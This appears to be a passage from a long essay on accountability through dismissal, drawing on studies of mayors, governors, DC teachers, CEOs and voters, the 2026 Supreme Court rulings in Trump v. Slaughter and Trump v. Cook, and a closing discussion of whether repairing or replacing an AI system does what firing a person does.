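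Information still helps voters carry out the threat of dismissal. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2006) compared towns audited before an election with towns audited afterwards. Publishing the audits reduced a sitting mayor's chance of re-election by about 20 per cent, and by more in towns with a radio station.

The threat of dismissal also seems to have improved ordinary administration. *Bolsa Escola* was a Brazilian programme that paid poor families to keep their children in school, and local officials chose the families. The lecture slides *Influence over Elected Officials* report a study of 236 municipalities by de Janvry, Finan and Sadoulet, in which the programme reduced the dropout rate by nearly 7 percentage points on average. The reduction was about 2 points larger under mayors who could be re-elected. This comparison has the same weakness as the one about corruption,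 because the mayors who could not stand again had already won twice.

### Governors, effort and competence

Second-term mayors have less to gain from working hard than first-term mayors, and they have also passed the test of re-election. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) separated these two effects by using changes in term limits for US governors between 1950 and 2000, when fourteen states that had limited their governors to one term began to allow two.

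A governor in the first of two possible terms and a governor limited to a single term have each won one election, but only the first has a reason to work toward winning another. The difference between their results should therefore reflect effort. A governor in a second and final term has no more reason to work than one limited to a single term, but has won reelection and has a term's experience, so the difference between their results should reflect competence.

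Taxes and spending per head were 3 to 5 per cent lower under governors who could stand again than under governors limited to a single term. They were lower by about the same amount under governors in a second and final term. The state's borrowing costs were slightly lower in both cases. Economic growth was nearly 0.7 percentage points a year higher under governors who could stand again, about a quarter of the average growth rate. The effect of competence on growth was smaller, and in the main sample it could have been due to chance.

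These results also explain why an earlier finding faded. In 1995, Besley and Case found that governors who could not stand again taxed and spent more, which suggested that elections restrained the others. The effect faded when they added more recent years. Alt and colleagues point out that most of the early governors who could not stand again were in their only term, while later ones had more often won re-election. The later group had as little reason to make an effort but were better at the job, and these two effects roughly cancelled out. Comparing only governors who could and could not stand again would therefore have wrongly suggested that elections no longer had any effect.

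The result on effort is evidence of deterrence, but the one on competence is weaker evidence of selection than it looks. A governor in a second term may be better because voters removed the worse ones or because the governor has learned the job, and Alt and colleagues cannot say how much each contributes. This matters because a state that never removed anybody would gain experienced governors too. The measures are also debatable. Alt and colleagues follow earlier research in treating low taxes and spending as signs of good performance, partly because voters tend to punish governors who raise them quickly, but a resident who wants better roads may not consider low spending a sign of good performance.

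Other studies they cite found a different balance between the two effects. Among Italian mayors, higher pay went with better performance, mostly because it brought more competent people into office. Among judges, those who faced challengers in partisan elections gave harsher sentences than those whom voters could only keep or reject. Most of that difference came from the judges' incentives, and less from who became a judge. Deterrence changed what the judges did, but harsh sentences may simply be popular, in which case the judges were pandering in the way Maskin and Tirole describe.

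### Teachers just below the line

Voters rarely tell politicians in advance what result they must achieve to stay in office. In 2009–10 the public schools of Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a rating system that specified the scores teachers needed to keep their jobs. Teachers received a score from 100 to 400, which for most of them depended mainly on five classroom observations. In the system's first three years, a score of 250 or more protected a teacher from dismissal under IMPACT. The schools immediately dismissed teachers who scored below 175, and they dismissed those who scored from 175 to 249, rated "minimally effective", if it happened twice in a row.

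In *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, Dee and Wyckoff (2015) compared teachers who scored just below 250 points with those who scored just above. A teacher with 248 points is probably about as good as one with 251, but only the first is threatened with dismissal. This design also accounts for regression to the mean. Both teachers may have had an unlucky year, but their scores should recover by about the same amount, so the recovery should not affect the difference between them.

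Dee and Wyckoff studied 4,178 yearly records of teachers and found that a low rating from the first year had no clear effect on whether teachers stayed or how well they taught. A low rating from the second year had a large effect on both. About 20 per cent of teachers just above the line left before the next school year, and teachers just below it were about 11 percentage points more likely to leave. Teachers just below the line who stayed scored 12.6 points more the following year than they otherwise would have. This gain is 0.27 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely teachers' scores differ, and about half of what a new teacher in Washington gains in the first three years on the job.

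The rules were the same in both years, but the threat of dismissal had become more believable. A bitterly fought mayoral election during the system's first year had put its survival in doubt. Then, in the summer of 2011, the schools dismissed teachers with two consecutive low ratings for the first time. Teachers apparently took the threat seriously once they had seen colleagues lose their jobs.

The departures are a form of selection, although these teachers chose to leave, and the figures exclude those whom the schools dismissed for a second low rating. The improvement among those who stayed looks like deterrence, but they may have been the teachers who already expected a better year. The threat would then have sorted the teachers without making any of them try harder, which is a different mechanism from deterrence. Dee and Wyckoff doubt that teachers could foresee a better year, and add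 that the distinction makes little difference to policy.

The results apply only to teachers close to the line, and the schools also provided coaches, so the threat was not the only influence. Principals knew which of their teachers were at risk and may have marked them generously, though visiting experts carried out two of the five observations. What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a US government service that reviews education research, found that the 2013 version of the paper did not meet its standards because it lacked the information needed to check who had dropped out of the sample and whether the two groups were alike to begin with. The review did not find that the result was wrong, and a journal published the paper in 2015.

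Teachers who reached 350 points also received a bonus of up to $25,000, and a second such score in a row could permanently raise their salary by as much as $27,000 a year. Those just above 350 scored about 10.9 points more the following year than those just below, nearly as large a gain as the threat of dismissal produced. This estimate is less reliable, because it shrinks when the comparison includes only teachers very close to 350. Still, it supports Fearon's decision to count rewards as well as penalties among the powers that make an agent accountable.

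Scores are also only a means to teaching children. *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (2017), by Melinda Adnot and colleagues, found that when teachers with low ratings left, pupils' achievement in the affected classes rose by 0.21 of a standard deviation in mathematics and 0.14 in reading. When other teachers left, results tended to fall slightly, though the fall could have been due to chance. This is the clearest evidence of selection in any of these studies, because the gain came from a change in who was teaching. However, teachers do not leave at random, and a school that loses several of them may be changing in other ways. *Teacher Evaluation and Teacher Turnover*, a later study of the same city by James and Wyckoff, also found that turnover improved teaching overall, though the effect varied greatly depending on who left. The better teachers seldom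 left, and those who did rarely gave the rating system as a reason.

### Why boards seldom dismiss chief executives

Company boards have more freedom to dismiss a chief executive than schools have to dismiss a teacher, and more money at stake, yet they openly dismiss very few. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), the economist Lucian Taylor put the rate for large US companies at about 2 per cent a year. To explain why it was so low, he modelled a board that gradually learns how able its chief executive is. He found that boards behaved as if each replacement cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributed most of that apparent cost to directors' own reluctance rather than to a real cost to the company. He estimated that shareholders would be about 3 per cent better off without that reluctance.

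These figures depend on the model and on how many departures count as dismissals. Companies often say that a chief executive has retired or wants to spend more time with family, whether or not that is true. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, avoid guessing which announcements are true by counting a departure as performance-induced if it would not have happened had the company done well. If, for example, 4 per cent of chief executives leave each year when their companies are doing well, and 8 per cent leave across all companies, then half of all departures are due to performance.

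Jenter and Lewellen use this method to estimate that poor performance causes between 38 and 55 per cent of departures, considerably more than the share that are openly forced. If they are right, part of the reluctance Taylor measured is probably reluctance to call a dismissal a dismissal. Their estimate shows that chief executives have reason to fear bad results, but not that the fear makes them work harder or that their successors do better. Taken alone, it is therefore evidence of neither deterrence nor selection.

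It is also unclear how well boards judge the people they dismiss. In an earlier, 2014 version of their paper, Jenter and Lewellen report that departures depend strongly on recent results and hardly at all on older ones, no matter how long the chief executive has held the job. A board that thought ability was fixed would consider the whole record and forgive one bad year after nine good ones. Boards instead act as if ability, or the fit between a person and a company, often changes. That may be sensible in a fast-moving industry, but a board that looks only at the last year or two is also more likely to mistake bad luck for bad management.

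Boards do seem to make the mistake of blaming chief executives for industry-wide downturns. Jenter and Kanaan's *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* examined 3,042 companies from 1993 to 2009, with 875 forced departures. Chief executives were significantly more likely to lose their jobs when their whole industry was doing badly. In an earlier version, covering the years to 2001, a fall in the industry's results from fairly good to fairly poor raised the chance of a forced departure by about half.

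A board that can't tell bad luck from idleness will dismiss some chief executives unfairly if it uses dismissal to deter idleness. But an industry's share prices are public, so a board could easily subtract the industry's decline from its own company's before judging anyone. When it doesn't, the chief executive's job becomes less secure without any added reward for effort. The best defence of these boards is that a crisis can reveal that a chief executive who did well enough in easy years is the wrong person for a hard one. Dismissal would then be reasonable even though nobody blames the chief executive for the crisis.

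Succession planning seems to help. *Changing of the Guards*, a study of US public companies, found that those with a succession plan learned faster about their chief executive's ability and relied mainly on information about their own company when they dismissed one. Well-run companies may be more likely both to have a plan and to judge their executives this way, though the result held after adjustment for other features of the company and its industry.

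### Sharks and voters

If directors struggle to allow for bad luck even with help from accountants and consultants, voters might do worse. In July 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey, and in November President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election. In their 2016 book *Democracy for Realists*, Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels estimate that the attacks reduced his share of the vote in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points. They also found that governing parties lost votes because of droughts and floods. They argue that voters who are suffering punish whoever is in office, whether or not the government could have done anything about it, and they call this *blind retrospection*.

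*Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, a 2018 paper by Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall, challenged the finding. They collected data on fatal shark attacks throughout US history and on presidential elections in every county from 1872 to 2012, and found little evidence that the attacks hurt the president's party. The effect in New Jersey also became smaller and less certain when they analysed the same election in other reasonable ways. Achen and Bartels stood by their result in a published reply.

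Fowler and Hall make the stronger case about sharks, since one election in a few counties is thin evidence for a general claim about voters. But their larger sample doesn't quite settle the question. Most shark attacks kill one swimmer and are soon forgotten, whereas the 1916 attacks kept visitors away from beach towns that depended on summer tourism. Voters might ignore a distant death and still punish a president for a ruined tourist season. The findings on droughts and floods do not depend on the shark findings.

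Even a real effect would not prove that voters are blind. After a storm, tenants can reasonably judge a manager on whether a builder was on call, though not on the storm itself. Similarly, a disaster gives voters a rare chance to see how a government copes under pressure, and some governments cope badly. Research cited by Alt and colleagues also suggests that voters make some allowance for circumstances, since they judged governors by how the state's economy did compared with the nation's. The boards in Jenter and Kanaan's study failed to make this kind of adjustment in full.

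The dispute affects deterrence and selection more than it affects Popper's case for removable governments. Politicians have less reason to prepare for a drought if they expect to lose office after one whatever they do, and voters who remove politicians because of the weather will lose some good leaders. But those voters can still remove a dangerous government.

### When only the name on the door changes

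Washington's teachers are the best case for dismissal, but most of the country has tried something similar with less success. Between 2009 and 2017, with strong encouragement from the Obama administration, 44 states and Washington, D.C. reformed how schools evaluated teachers. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) compared pupils' results before and after the reforms, making use of their different start dates across states. It found no detectable effect on average. The estimates rule out an improvement of more than about 0.015 of a standard deviation in mathematics, or of one percentage point in the share of pupils who finished high school.

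The average may hide differences between states. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, described an earlier version of the study in which the reforms worked very well in about six states and results fell in about six others. But Bleiberg and colleagues found little evidence that states with more rigorous systems on paper did better. The study therefore shows neither deterrence nor selection, though it doesn't rule out either in particular places.

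The most obvious reason is that most schools hardly used their new power. Nationally, schools rated fewer than 1 per cent of teachers as unsatisfactory and seldom dismissed anyone for poor performance. In Washington, about 15 per cent of teachers received ratings below "effective" in 2011–12, and the schools dismissed nearly 4 per cent a year. Elsewhere, states faced political opposition, and head teachers had little time to observe teachers carefully.

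Selection also has a limited effect because dismissal replaces few teachers. Bleiberg and colleagues cite simulations in which schools dismiss 10 to 20 per cent of teachers in their first or second year. That is only 0.5 to 1 per cent of all teachers, and it would raise pupils' results by 0.01 to 0.02 of a standard deviation. A class that exchanges a poor teacher for a good one may gain a great deal, as some did in Washington, but most classes keep the same teacher. Dismissal can therefore improve a whole school system quickly only if it changes the behaviour of the teachers who stay.

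The results of dismissal also depend on who is available to replace the people dismissed. Washington paid its best teachers much more and could replace weak teachers with better ones. Elsewhere, according to national surveys, the reforms made teachers feel less secure and less satisfied without raising their pay. That can't have made it easier to recruit the better teachers the reforms were supposed to bring in.

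The Dutch football clubs readily used their power to dismiss managers. They could see every result, and somebody was always willing to take the job. But a few bad weeks are weak evidence of a manager's ability, because injuries, stronger opponents and luck can also cause a run of defeats. The clubs were probably dismissing managers who were no worse than average and hiring replacements who were no better than the managers they dismissed.

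## Removal at will as accountability in American government

In June 2026 a majority of the US Supreme Court held that senior officials can answer to the president, and through him to the public, only if he is free to dismiss them. The evidence on mayors, teachers and football managers concerns whether dismissal improves performance. The Court's argument is about whom officials answer to, so it could be right even if dismissal never improved their performance.

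The dispute was about two kinds of dismissal. *Removal at will* requires no stated reason, while *removal for cause* is allowed only on grounds set by law, such as neglect of duty.

### Two dismissals at the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American law on competition and consumer protection. Congress created it in 1914 with five members serving seven-year terms, no more than three of them from the same party, and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats then serving, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance.

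Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had a nearly identical precedent. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his lost pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC mostly assisted Congress and the courts and held no part of the president's executive power, so Congress could protect commissioners from dismissal without cause.

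In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court rejected that view by six votes to three. The commission makes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them in the government's name, and the majority considered all of this executive work. They held that the president may remove commissioners at will and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision.

### From the commissioner to the voter

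Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the choice made in 1787 to give executive power to one person instead of a council. Alexander Hamilton had defended that choice by arguing that people who share power can blame one another, so the public cannot tell whom to punish. A single president cannot shift blame this way. But nobody can run a government alone, so the president needs officers to act for him. In Roberts's view, they use the president's power, not their own, and he must answer for what they do with it. He can do that only if he controls them, which requires being able to dismiss them at will. The officers are then answerable to the president, who is answerable to the voters.

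The idea of a chain comes from James Madison. When the first Congress was setting up the departments of government in 1789, it had to decide how their heads could be removed. Some members thought the Senate must agree to every removal, and others thought Congress could adopt any rule it liked. Madison argued that the power was the president's. He said that only this arrangement would preserve the "chain of dependence," in which officers of every rank depend on the president and the president depends on the community.

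Roberts's argument is a demanding form of the claim that accountability requires the power to replace. Congress had never stopped the president from removing a commissioner who neglected her work, but Roberts held that officers remain accountable to the president only if he can remove them for any reason or none. He did not argue that accountability consists only of being removable. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, wrote separately that accountability through elections is good but "cannot be the only thing".

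The argument is also about removal more than replacement. The president can dismiss a commissioner alone but needs the Senate's consent to appoint the next one, and on the day of the ruling the FTC had two members instead of five. Roberts did not think that being unable to fill a vacancy makes a president less responsible. He discussed a 1790 board that managed the national debt and included the vice president and the chief justice. He argued that the president could have removed either man from the board, though he could not name another vice president or chief justice to take the seat, and that he was therefore responsible for the conduct of whoever remained, whether or not he removed them.

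This is the most original part of the argument, because it explains how the power to dismiss can matter even when nobody uses or fears it. Unlike deterrence and selection, which work on the agent, this effect works on the principal. A board that could have dismissed its manager at any time cannot tell the injured tenant that the manager was beyond its control. By keeping the manager, the board takes on some responsibility for how the roofs are looked after.

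### Whether one president needs a free hand

Hamilton's worry about shared power is reasonable, and Popper had the same worry about coalition governments. But it supports having one president, who could still work under limits on whom he may dismiss. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that Hamilton said in 1788 that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. Roberts replied that scholars still debate whether "displace" meant "remove" or "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton clearly counted removal among the president's powers. If Hamilton meant "remove", he at first saw no conflict between having a single president and limiting removal.

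The two sides also disagreed about what Madison's victory in 1789 had settled. According to Sotomayor, the House debated whether the president could remove officers without the Senate's consent, but never decided whether Congress could limit his reasons for removing them. Roberts thought these were the same question, since Congress cannot limit a power that the Constitution gives to the president.

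Soon after that debate, Madison turned to the comptroller of the Treasury, whose work resembled a judge's. He said there might be strong reasons why such an officer should not serve at the president's pleasure. Sotomayor took this as support for removal for cause. Roberts answered that Madison proposed a fixed term of years, which the president could cut short. Roberts has the better reading of the proposal. But under it the comptroller would have depended on the president to stay in office and on the Senate to get another term, so Madison was willing to depart from his own single chain of dependence for at least one officer.

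The next step in the argument is that a president who answers for his officers must control them. Some control is certainly necessary, since it would be unfair to blame a board for a manager it couldn't influence, but it is harder to say how much. Sotomayor listed several means of control that presidents had without removal at will. A president often chooses an agency's chair, can influence its policies through the budget, and could always remove an FTC commissioner who did her job badly. She added that the commission's priorities had visibly shifted under Presidents Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden, while its members were protected from removal at will.

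The events of early 2025 support her. On his first day in office, Trump named a new chair of the FTC. The previous chair, Lina Khan, soon resigned, as is customary, leaving two Republicans and two Democrats. His nominee for the empty seat was already before the Senate when he dismissed Slaughter and Bedoya. If the Senate had confirmed the nominee, the president could have expected a three-to-two majority without dismissing anyone.

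Roberts replied that protecting agencies from the president gives Congress more influence over them, so they are still subject to politics. He based this partly on an article that Elena Kagan, who joined Sotomayor's dissent, wrote as an academic in 2001. It is a serious objection to the idea that protected officials simply follow the evidence. Voters can easily identify the president, but few would notice a congressional committee pressuring a trade commissioner. Still, the objection shows that protected officials are accountable to more than one body.

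The power to dismiss an agent gives the principal control only if both believe the principal might use it. Gorsuch notes in his opinion that the law creating the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, does not protect its members from removal. In practice they had still been independent, and courts had assumed they were protected. Officials may therefore act as though they were safe, and presidents may leave them alone, whatever the statute says.

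### What a president cannot do with removal for cause

The strongest argument for removal at will concerns officials who work honestly and hard against the policy that voters have just chosen. They have not neglected any duty, so a rule that allows removal only for cause may protect them. William Humphrey, for example, was a firm conservative who had called the FTC an instrument of oppression while he was one of its commissioners, and he had about five years left to serve when Roosevelt was trying to carry out the New Deal. Similarly, a board that can remove a manager only for cause could dismiss one who ignored the roofs, but it might have to keep one who inspected them every week and disagreed with the board about which to repair first.

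Roberts quoted President Ulysses Grant's question about an earlier law on removals: "What faith can an Executive put in officials forced upon him?" Grant's concern is reasonable, but Congress had not forced Humphrey or Slaughter on the presidency. Earlier presidents had nominated both, and Trump himself had first nominated Slaughter in 2018.

Sotomayor argued that Congress meant protection from removal to frustrate presidents, because some decisions should not change with every election or depend on who is owed a favour. A company under investigation benefits if a commissioner can rule in its favour without risking her job, and its competitors benefit if she can rule against it just as safely. In Ferejohn's terms, removal for cause is a form of legal accountability because it holds a commissioner to a standard set in advance, while removal at will is political because it lets the president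 judge her as he pleases. Commissioners were therefore already accountable before the ruling, which replaced legal accountability with political accountability.

Under the old rule, a commissioner risked her post by doing the work badly, but now she also risks it by displeasing the president, even if she does the work well. Senator Daniel Webster warned in 1835 that a broad power of removal would produce "pliant subserviancy" among officials. Maskin and Tirole describe the same kind of pandering, but to voters rather than to a president. If a commissioner's task is to carry out the president's policy on mergers, voters may need some pliancy from her. Pliancy is much more dangerous when she has to decide whether a particular company broke the law.

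Gorsuch shared part of this concern even though he voted with the majority. Congress had given agencies like the FTC power to write rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, perhaps because it thought presidents could not control them. The president now controls all of these powers. Gorsuch imagined a business out of favour with the White House. It might fend off an investigation by the broadcasting regulator, then face a new FTC rule against one of its trade practices and a case before the workplace safety agency.

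Removal at will may also give presidents less control than Roberts assumed. The law professor Aziz Huq has argued that dismissal is too blunt a tool to steer policy. Suppose a president dislikes two of the fifty decisions that a commissioner made last year. To remove her over those two, he must lose the person who made all fifty and find a successor whom the Senate will accept. Most disagreements don't justify that trouble, as the commissioner knows, so a president who wants a different outcome in one case will usually do better to call the commission's chair.

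Removal is a blunt tool, but that matters less if dismissing a few officials leads the rest to change their behavior. Teachers in Washington, D.C., began to take their ratings seriously after the schools dismissed some of their colleagues, and commissioners at other agencies presumably noticed Slaughter's dismissal. But the teachers knew what score they had to reach, while officials who know only that they must fit the president's priorities have to guess what he wants, and may go further than he would ask.

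Slaughter's lawyers proposed that courts accept any reasonable limit on removal. Roberts also replied that under this rule, Congress could take the Department of Education, the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department out of the president's control. Sotomayor answered that Congress had done nothing like that in ninety years under *Humphrey's Executor*. If it tried, courts could still strike down a limit that prevented the president from doing his job. A clear rule has advantages over a vague one, but the danger Roberts described was hypothetical, and he struck down protections that had long been in force.

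### The link between the president and the voters

Even if every officer obeys the president, the public gains control only if the president has to care what the public thinks of those officers' work. Roberts said little about this condition. He wrote that when officials use power badly, the people know whom to blame and whom to fire.

Voters can fire only the president, though, and each has just one vote. The FTC alone administers some 80 statutes, covering matters such as company mergers, websites that collect children's data and manipulation in the sale of petrol. A voter may approve of what it does about children's data and dislike what it does about mergers, and must also weigh taxes, wars and the other candidate. Unless the commission causes a scandal, its work will hardly affect the election result.

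The president's incentive can be weak, as the Calculation used for the manager and the roofs also shows. Suppose that supervising the FTC closely would raise a president's chance of re-election by one in a thousand. The supervision would be worthwhile only if re-election were worth more than a thousand times the trouble. It may well be worth that much to the president, who could probably still win more votes by spending the same hours on something else.

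The Twenty-second Amendment, in force since 1951, prevents anyone from winning the presidency more than twice, so in a second term the rise is zero and no value is high enough. When Madison described his chain in 1789, the Constitution had no such limit, and every president could seek re-election. Trump dismissed Slaughter about two months into his second term. The Brazilian mayors who stole more in their final term suggest that losing the chance of re-election can matter, although far more journalists and prosecutors watch a president than a small-town mayor.

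A defender of the ruling can point to other pressures. Presidents care about their reputations and usually want their party to win the next election. They also need public support between elections to get anything through Congress. If the FTC did something outrageous, a president who could dismiss its members would face immediate demands to dismiss them, and could not claim that the law prevented it. This is probably the best case for the last link, because it does not depend on voters weighing 80 statutes when they vote. But this pressure applies only to the few decisions that cause an outcry, which leaves the rest to the president's own judgement.

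The defender can also say that a weak link to voters is better than none, because voters have even less control over a commissioner whom nobody can remove over policy. But under the old arrangement, presidents nominated commissioners, the Senate confirmed them, Congress controlled their funds, and companies could challenge their decisions in court. Some of these checks remain, but Congress may find it difficult to correct a president who misuses his new control. As Gorsuch explained, Congress can hand over a power by a simple majority, but it needs enough votes to override a veto if the president opposes taking the power back.

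### What the public and officials think

Sotomayor admitted that neither she nor the majority knew for certain whether the change would bring the accountability that Roberts expected. *Presidential Administration and the Accountability Illusion* (Feinstein, 2025) offers some evidence on whether the public thinks presidential control makes agencies more accountable. In experiments with more than 5,000 participants, some considered an agency over which the president had one of three powers: appointing its decision-makers, removing them for any reason, or reviewing the rules they proposed. Others considered an agency insulated from politics. Participants were no more likely to regard the agency as accountable to people like them when the president had one of these powers.

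Perceived accountability can differ from actual accountability. People can trust an agency that nobody checks or distrust one that is closely checked, and few of them have reason to study how regulators work. The experiments therefore cannot show that presidential control fails to make agencies accountable, but they do bear on Roberts's argument, which depends on what voters perceive. The president has to fear blame for what an agency does, and voters will blame him only if they connect the agency with him and think their opinion of it counts. Feinstein relates the result to political division in the United States. Someone who voted against the president may well feel that his control over an agency puts it further out of reach.

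*The Accountable Bureaucrat* (2023), by Anya Bernstein and Cristina Rodríguez, draws on interviews with people who had worked in federal agencies. Based on their accounts, it locates accountability in the daily scrutiny that officials give one another's work, which is quite different from a chain. When a lawyer asks an economist to defend an estimate and gets a better one, the exchange involves some of the answerability that Bovens and Waldron consider essential, even though neither official can dismiss the other. This scrutiny also reaches the thousands of small decisions that no president will hear about.

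Interviews of this kind have a weakness, since officials are likely to think well of the checks they operate themselves. Colleagues who question one another every day may also share the same assumptions, and a voter who rejects those assumptions gets no say. Scrutiny among colleagues can improve how officials carry out a policy, but it can't give the public a different policy, which is the problem Madison's chain is meant to address.

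### A governor who had no chance to answer

On the same day, Roberts wrote another majority opinion, about the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its seven governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". On 20 August 2025 the head of a housing finance agency published a letter accusing one of them, Lisa Cook, of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the bank, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get better loans. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted that she must resign, and on 25 August he sent her a letter of dismissal. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before in the bank's 111-year history.

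In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while the courts considered her case, because the president had not given her a proper chance to respond to the accusation against her. The majority found that the law that created the Federal Reserve required him to give her that chance. When Congress passed the law in 1913, earlier decisions had established that an officer with a fixed term and protection from removal must have notice of the charges and a hearing. The justices did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, or whether the accusation would be a good enough reason to remove her.

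The hearing can be modest and conducted entirely in writing, but the president must give the governor some explanation of the evidence, a way to reply and a deadline. A social media post demanding her resignation did not qualify. Roberts cited a 1615 English case in which the judge Edward Coke said: "A removal, without hearing the party removed, is bad." Roberts accepted that a reply might not have changed the president's mind, but the government had acknowledged that the right to a hearing does not depend on proving that the reply would succeed.

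The requirement follows naturally from removal for cause. If the president may remove a governor only for a good reason, somebody has to find out whether the reason is true, and the governor may have the documents that settle it. Under removal at will, the president needs no reason, so even an excellent account of Slaughter's work at the FTC would not have affected whether her dismissal was lawful.

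The justices also discussed what would be a good reason to remove a governor, without fully defining it. The government argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence would do. Cook argued that only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post counted. Roberts rejected the first test as too lenient and the second as too strict. He thought the main question was whether the charge really suggests that the governor is unfit for the post, or whether the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement. At the FTC, the president may now remove officials simply to replace them with more congenial ones.

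The two opinions describe the same effect of dismissal, but Roberts judged it in opposite ways. In *Trump v. Cook*, he wrote that if governors could lose their jobs over any alleged misstep, that knowledge would weigh on them as they decided how to vote. He thought nothing could do more damage to the independence that Congress wanted for the Federal Reserve. A trade commissioner who can lose her job at any moment will feel the same pressure when she votes, but in her case Roberts called the result accountability.

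Roberts justified the difference mainly by history. The first Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 whose directors answered only to private shareholders. Hamilton had warned that even the suspicion of political interference would ruin the bank's credit, and the majority regarded the Federal Reserve as its successor. The distinction also has a practical justification, since presidents facing an election are tempted to seek cheap loans now and leave the inflation for later. Maskin and Tirole give a similar reason for leaving technical decisions with slow results to officials whom voters can't remove. They would keep such officials' powers narrow, and Roberts likewise said he was not suggesting that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new powers far removed from monetary policy.

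But other agencies also make technical decisions whose results appear slowly. Sotomayor, who voted with Roberts on the Federal Reserve, asked why the same reasoning should not protect them too. Her examples of agencies that stood to lose their protection included the nuclear power regulator. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who voted with Roberts on the FTC and against him on the Federal Reserve, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the rule that presidents can remove high-level executive officers at will. The justices left open whether some other officers, such as Tax Court judges, might also keep their protection.

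If officials were accountable only when the president could dismiss them at will, the Federal Reserve officials who set American interest rates would not be accountable. The majority accepted their independence without saying that it made them unaccountable. Members of Congress question the Fed's leaders in public, and governors have to defend their decisions to colleagues who can outvote them. The president can try again to remove Governor Lisa Cook if he first tells her what the evidence is and considers her answer.

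## Whether replacing an AI system does what dismissing a person does

A page often shared online, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course, states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. If that is right, the company that owns the flats should not let software decide which roof to repair first, even if the software decides better than any manager.

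Nobody has confirmed where the page came from. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the image to a February 2017 tweet, whose author said it came from internal IBM training. Someone had found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it, but this is weak evidence against an IBM origin because branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive. The page's date and source therefore rest on one person's account, though the argument doesn't depend on either.

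The argument depends on a premise missing from the page, that nobody should give a management decision to something people can't hold accountable. Most replies dispute the first sentence instead of this premise.

### Masley's reply

The fullest attack comes from the blogger Andy Masley's post *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, probably written around November 2025. People had been sharing the IBM page because a driverless Waymo taxi had run over a cat in San Francisco.

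When people say that nobody can hold a computer accountable, Masley thinks they mean that nobody can socially punish it. He accepts that, but he regards punishment as only a means to better behaviour or less harm, and a clumsy one, since many people are punished and go on behaving terribly. He says owners can also do things to a computer that would be monstrous to do to an employee. They can watch everything it does, alter its workings until the fault is gone, or throw it away for one that is half a second faster. He compares altering it to performing neurosurgery on a worker who keeps giving wrong answers. He concludes that computers are much easier to hold accountable than people, and that people already hold them to higher standards.

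The cat is his main example. He estimates that human drivers probably run over 75 to 150 times as many animals as Waymo's cars do over the same distance. Many of those drivers speed away before anyone can read the number plate. A Waymo car has the company's name painted on it, and the company can change the software.

Masley's first premise, about the purpose of accountability, is close to Kun's view that punishment is a tool for improving future conduct. One reader objected that destroying a contaminated batch of medicine is quality control, not punishment. Masley replied that people who ask for accountability really want quality control. If he is right, a company that repairs a lift has held the lift accountable, and the word no longer applies only to agents that owe somebody an account.

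But the answer also weakens the maxim. If quality control produces better decisions about roofs than any threat could, the board has little reason to reserve the job for a human merely because it could punish one. Masley can be wrong about the word "accountability" and still be right about who should decide, but only to the extent that better decisions are all anyone wanted. The tenant with the broken arm also wants compensation, which next year's schedule won't provide.

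The second premise, that punishment is clumsy and often useless, goes too far. The threat of removal seems to have worked on Brazilian mayors and on teachers in Washington. Unlike repair, punishment also works in advance, on people nobody has caught and in situations nobody has foreseen. A repair to the scheduling software deals with failures that somebody has already found or thought to test for, while a manager who fears dismissal has a reason to check a roof that no tenant has complained about.

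A defender of Masley could reply that a well-made system might take precautions without fear, as conscientious managers do. That seems right, but the board then needs a way to know that the system is well made before a ceiling collapses.

### Repairs that outsiders cannot check

The third premise is that people can watch, alter and replace a computer more thoroughly than a person. This is true for the computer's owner, but the most persuasive objections under Masley's post concern people who don't own it.

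One reader imagined an employee, Alice, who rejects every job applicant whose name begins with B. If her company fires her, the public can see that she has gone. If it says it has operated on her brain instead, nobody outside the company can tell whether the operation removed her prejudice. A company that doesn't care about fair hiring could save money with a token operation and say that the problem was fixed. Firing Alice doesn't guarantee fair hiring either, because the company may have told her successor to reject the same people, but the successor is a different person and may refuse.

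The same reader conceded that this trick is harder with a driver who runs over squirrels, because the next dead squirrel would expose the company. So the objection is strong only where failures happen out of public view. A rejected applicant, for example, sees one rejection and would need to collect hundreds of others to find the pattern.

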